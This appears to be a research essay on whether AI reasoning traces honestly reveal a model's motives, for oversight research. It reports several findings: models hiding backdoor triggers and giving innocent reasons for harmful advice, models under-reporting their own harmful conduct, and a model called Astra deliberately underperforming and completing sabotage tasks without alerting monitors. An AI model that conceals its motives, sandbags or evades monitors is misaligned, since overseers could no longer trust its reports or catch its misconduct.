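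The trace fails the accuracy test, because position influenced the choice much more than the trace suggests. It might be partly right, if Qwen reliably chooses a show only when it is both famous and near the top. Putting an obscure show first would help test this. An outsider could also have written everything in the trace, since anyone justifying the choice could mention the show's success. Like the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings, Qwen gave a sensible reason for a choice that position had largely determined.

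The appendix presents this as a qualitative example and leaves a systematic study for later, so it doesn't show how often traces give the wrong cause. It also reports behaviours that a reader couldn't predict from the trace even though the trace contained nothing false. Still, traces may be useful on average. Claude Opus 4.8, as the outside predictor, scored 0.87 on claims about Qwen with reasoning on and 0.81 with reasoning off (guessing scores 0.5). The researchers think the visible reasoning may have helped, but the two sets of claims came from different responses, so the behaviours in the reasoning-on set may just have been easier to predict.

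Fine-tuning lets experimenters know a model's tendency in advance. Turpin and colleagues cite experiments by James Chua and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' traces sometimes revealed and sometimes concealed a harmful tendency or hidden trigger acquired in training. Some models wrote openly about deceiving the user, although nobody had trained them to do so. In other traces, models gave innocent-sounding reasons for harmful answers.

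A reasoning trace that names a hidden trigger is better evidence of privileged self-access than one that admits to following a professor's suggestion. Someone who reads only the prompt has no reason to suspect that a particular phrase makes the model behave badly, so by that standard the model has information about itself that a reader lacks. But an outside model that had seen the training examples might also infer the trigger, so a fair comparison would have to include one.

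A model may identify the right trigger for its behavior but invent the explanation. Suppose a model correctly reports in its reasoning trace that a country's name led it to give bad advice, and adds that this happened because it believes the country is corrupt. Researchers could test that explanation by asking the model unrelated questions about the country. If its answers showed no sign of the belief, the explanation would probably be false.

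The innocent-sounding traces are harder to interpret because the same text could come from a model that has no access to its motives for giving harmful advice or from one that has learned to make such advice sound reasonable.

### Leaving a motive out and having no access to it

A model's trace will leave out its motive if the model has no information about the motive, or if it has the information somewhere in its activations but is unable to use it in a report, as OLMo 3 was early in its training. A trace can also leave out a motive that the model could easily have reported if its training or instructions had encouraged it to.

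There is some evidence that models often leave out what they could report. Without any training, Qwen3-235B wrote more revealing traces when the prompt described the simulation test it would face, though this effect was 25 points smaller than that of training. Hase and Potts infer that chat models can to some extent tell whether a cue decided their answer. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer didn't consistently help, so the omissions don't seem to come from a lack of space.

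Models also describe themselves too favourably. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models reported less harmful conduct when asked about their own behaviour than when asked the same question about a generic AI agent. The same bias might explain why a model that expects AI agents to misuse a tool, but doesn't say so of itself, writes reasoning that doesn't mention misuse. Such a bias in reporting wouldn't show whether the model has access to its motives.

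Omissions from written reasoning may be harder to interpret in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

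These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In ordinary use, a trace might contain less incriminating information because the model misbehaves less, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But better behaviour wouldn't explain how it evades monitors when told to.

The evasion tests clearly show that a model can know its motive and still leave it out of its reasoning trace. Astra got its aim from the instructions, acted on it, and kept it out of the trace. This is no evidence for or against privileged access, because anyone who read the instructions would also know the aim. But it does change what we can infer when a trace omits a motive. Inability was a plausible explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, but a model that can control its trace this well could equally have chosen not to write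 the motive down.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in coded text, and thinks the risk of evasion may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Many choices of the kind discussed here need little. A model can choose between two pairs of headphones without writing anything first, and the cues in Turpin and colleagues' experiment were also simple enough to follow without written reasoning. The cause of such a choice may never appear in the written reasoning, so a monitor could read all of it and still miss the cause.

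To distinguish omission from lack of access, researchers could start with choices like Qwen's, where counterfactual tests have identified a cause that the trace leaves out. They could then ask both the target model and an outside model which of several possible causes had mattered. The outside model would have read the same conversation and trained on the same number of the target's choices. If the target was right more often, and a near-copy without access to the original run's activations could not match it, the target would have had private information that its trace omitted. Like any comparison against a copy, this test works best when the experimenters have altered those activations in the original run.

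If the target did no better than the outsider, it might still have access that it hadn't learned to express. Researchers could train it to admit other causes and then test it on position, as Turpin and colleagues did with their held-out cues. The test would need some lists where the first show wins because of its position and others where the model would choose the same show wherever it appeared. A model that had merely learned to blame position would wrongly do so for the second kind of list too.
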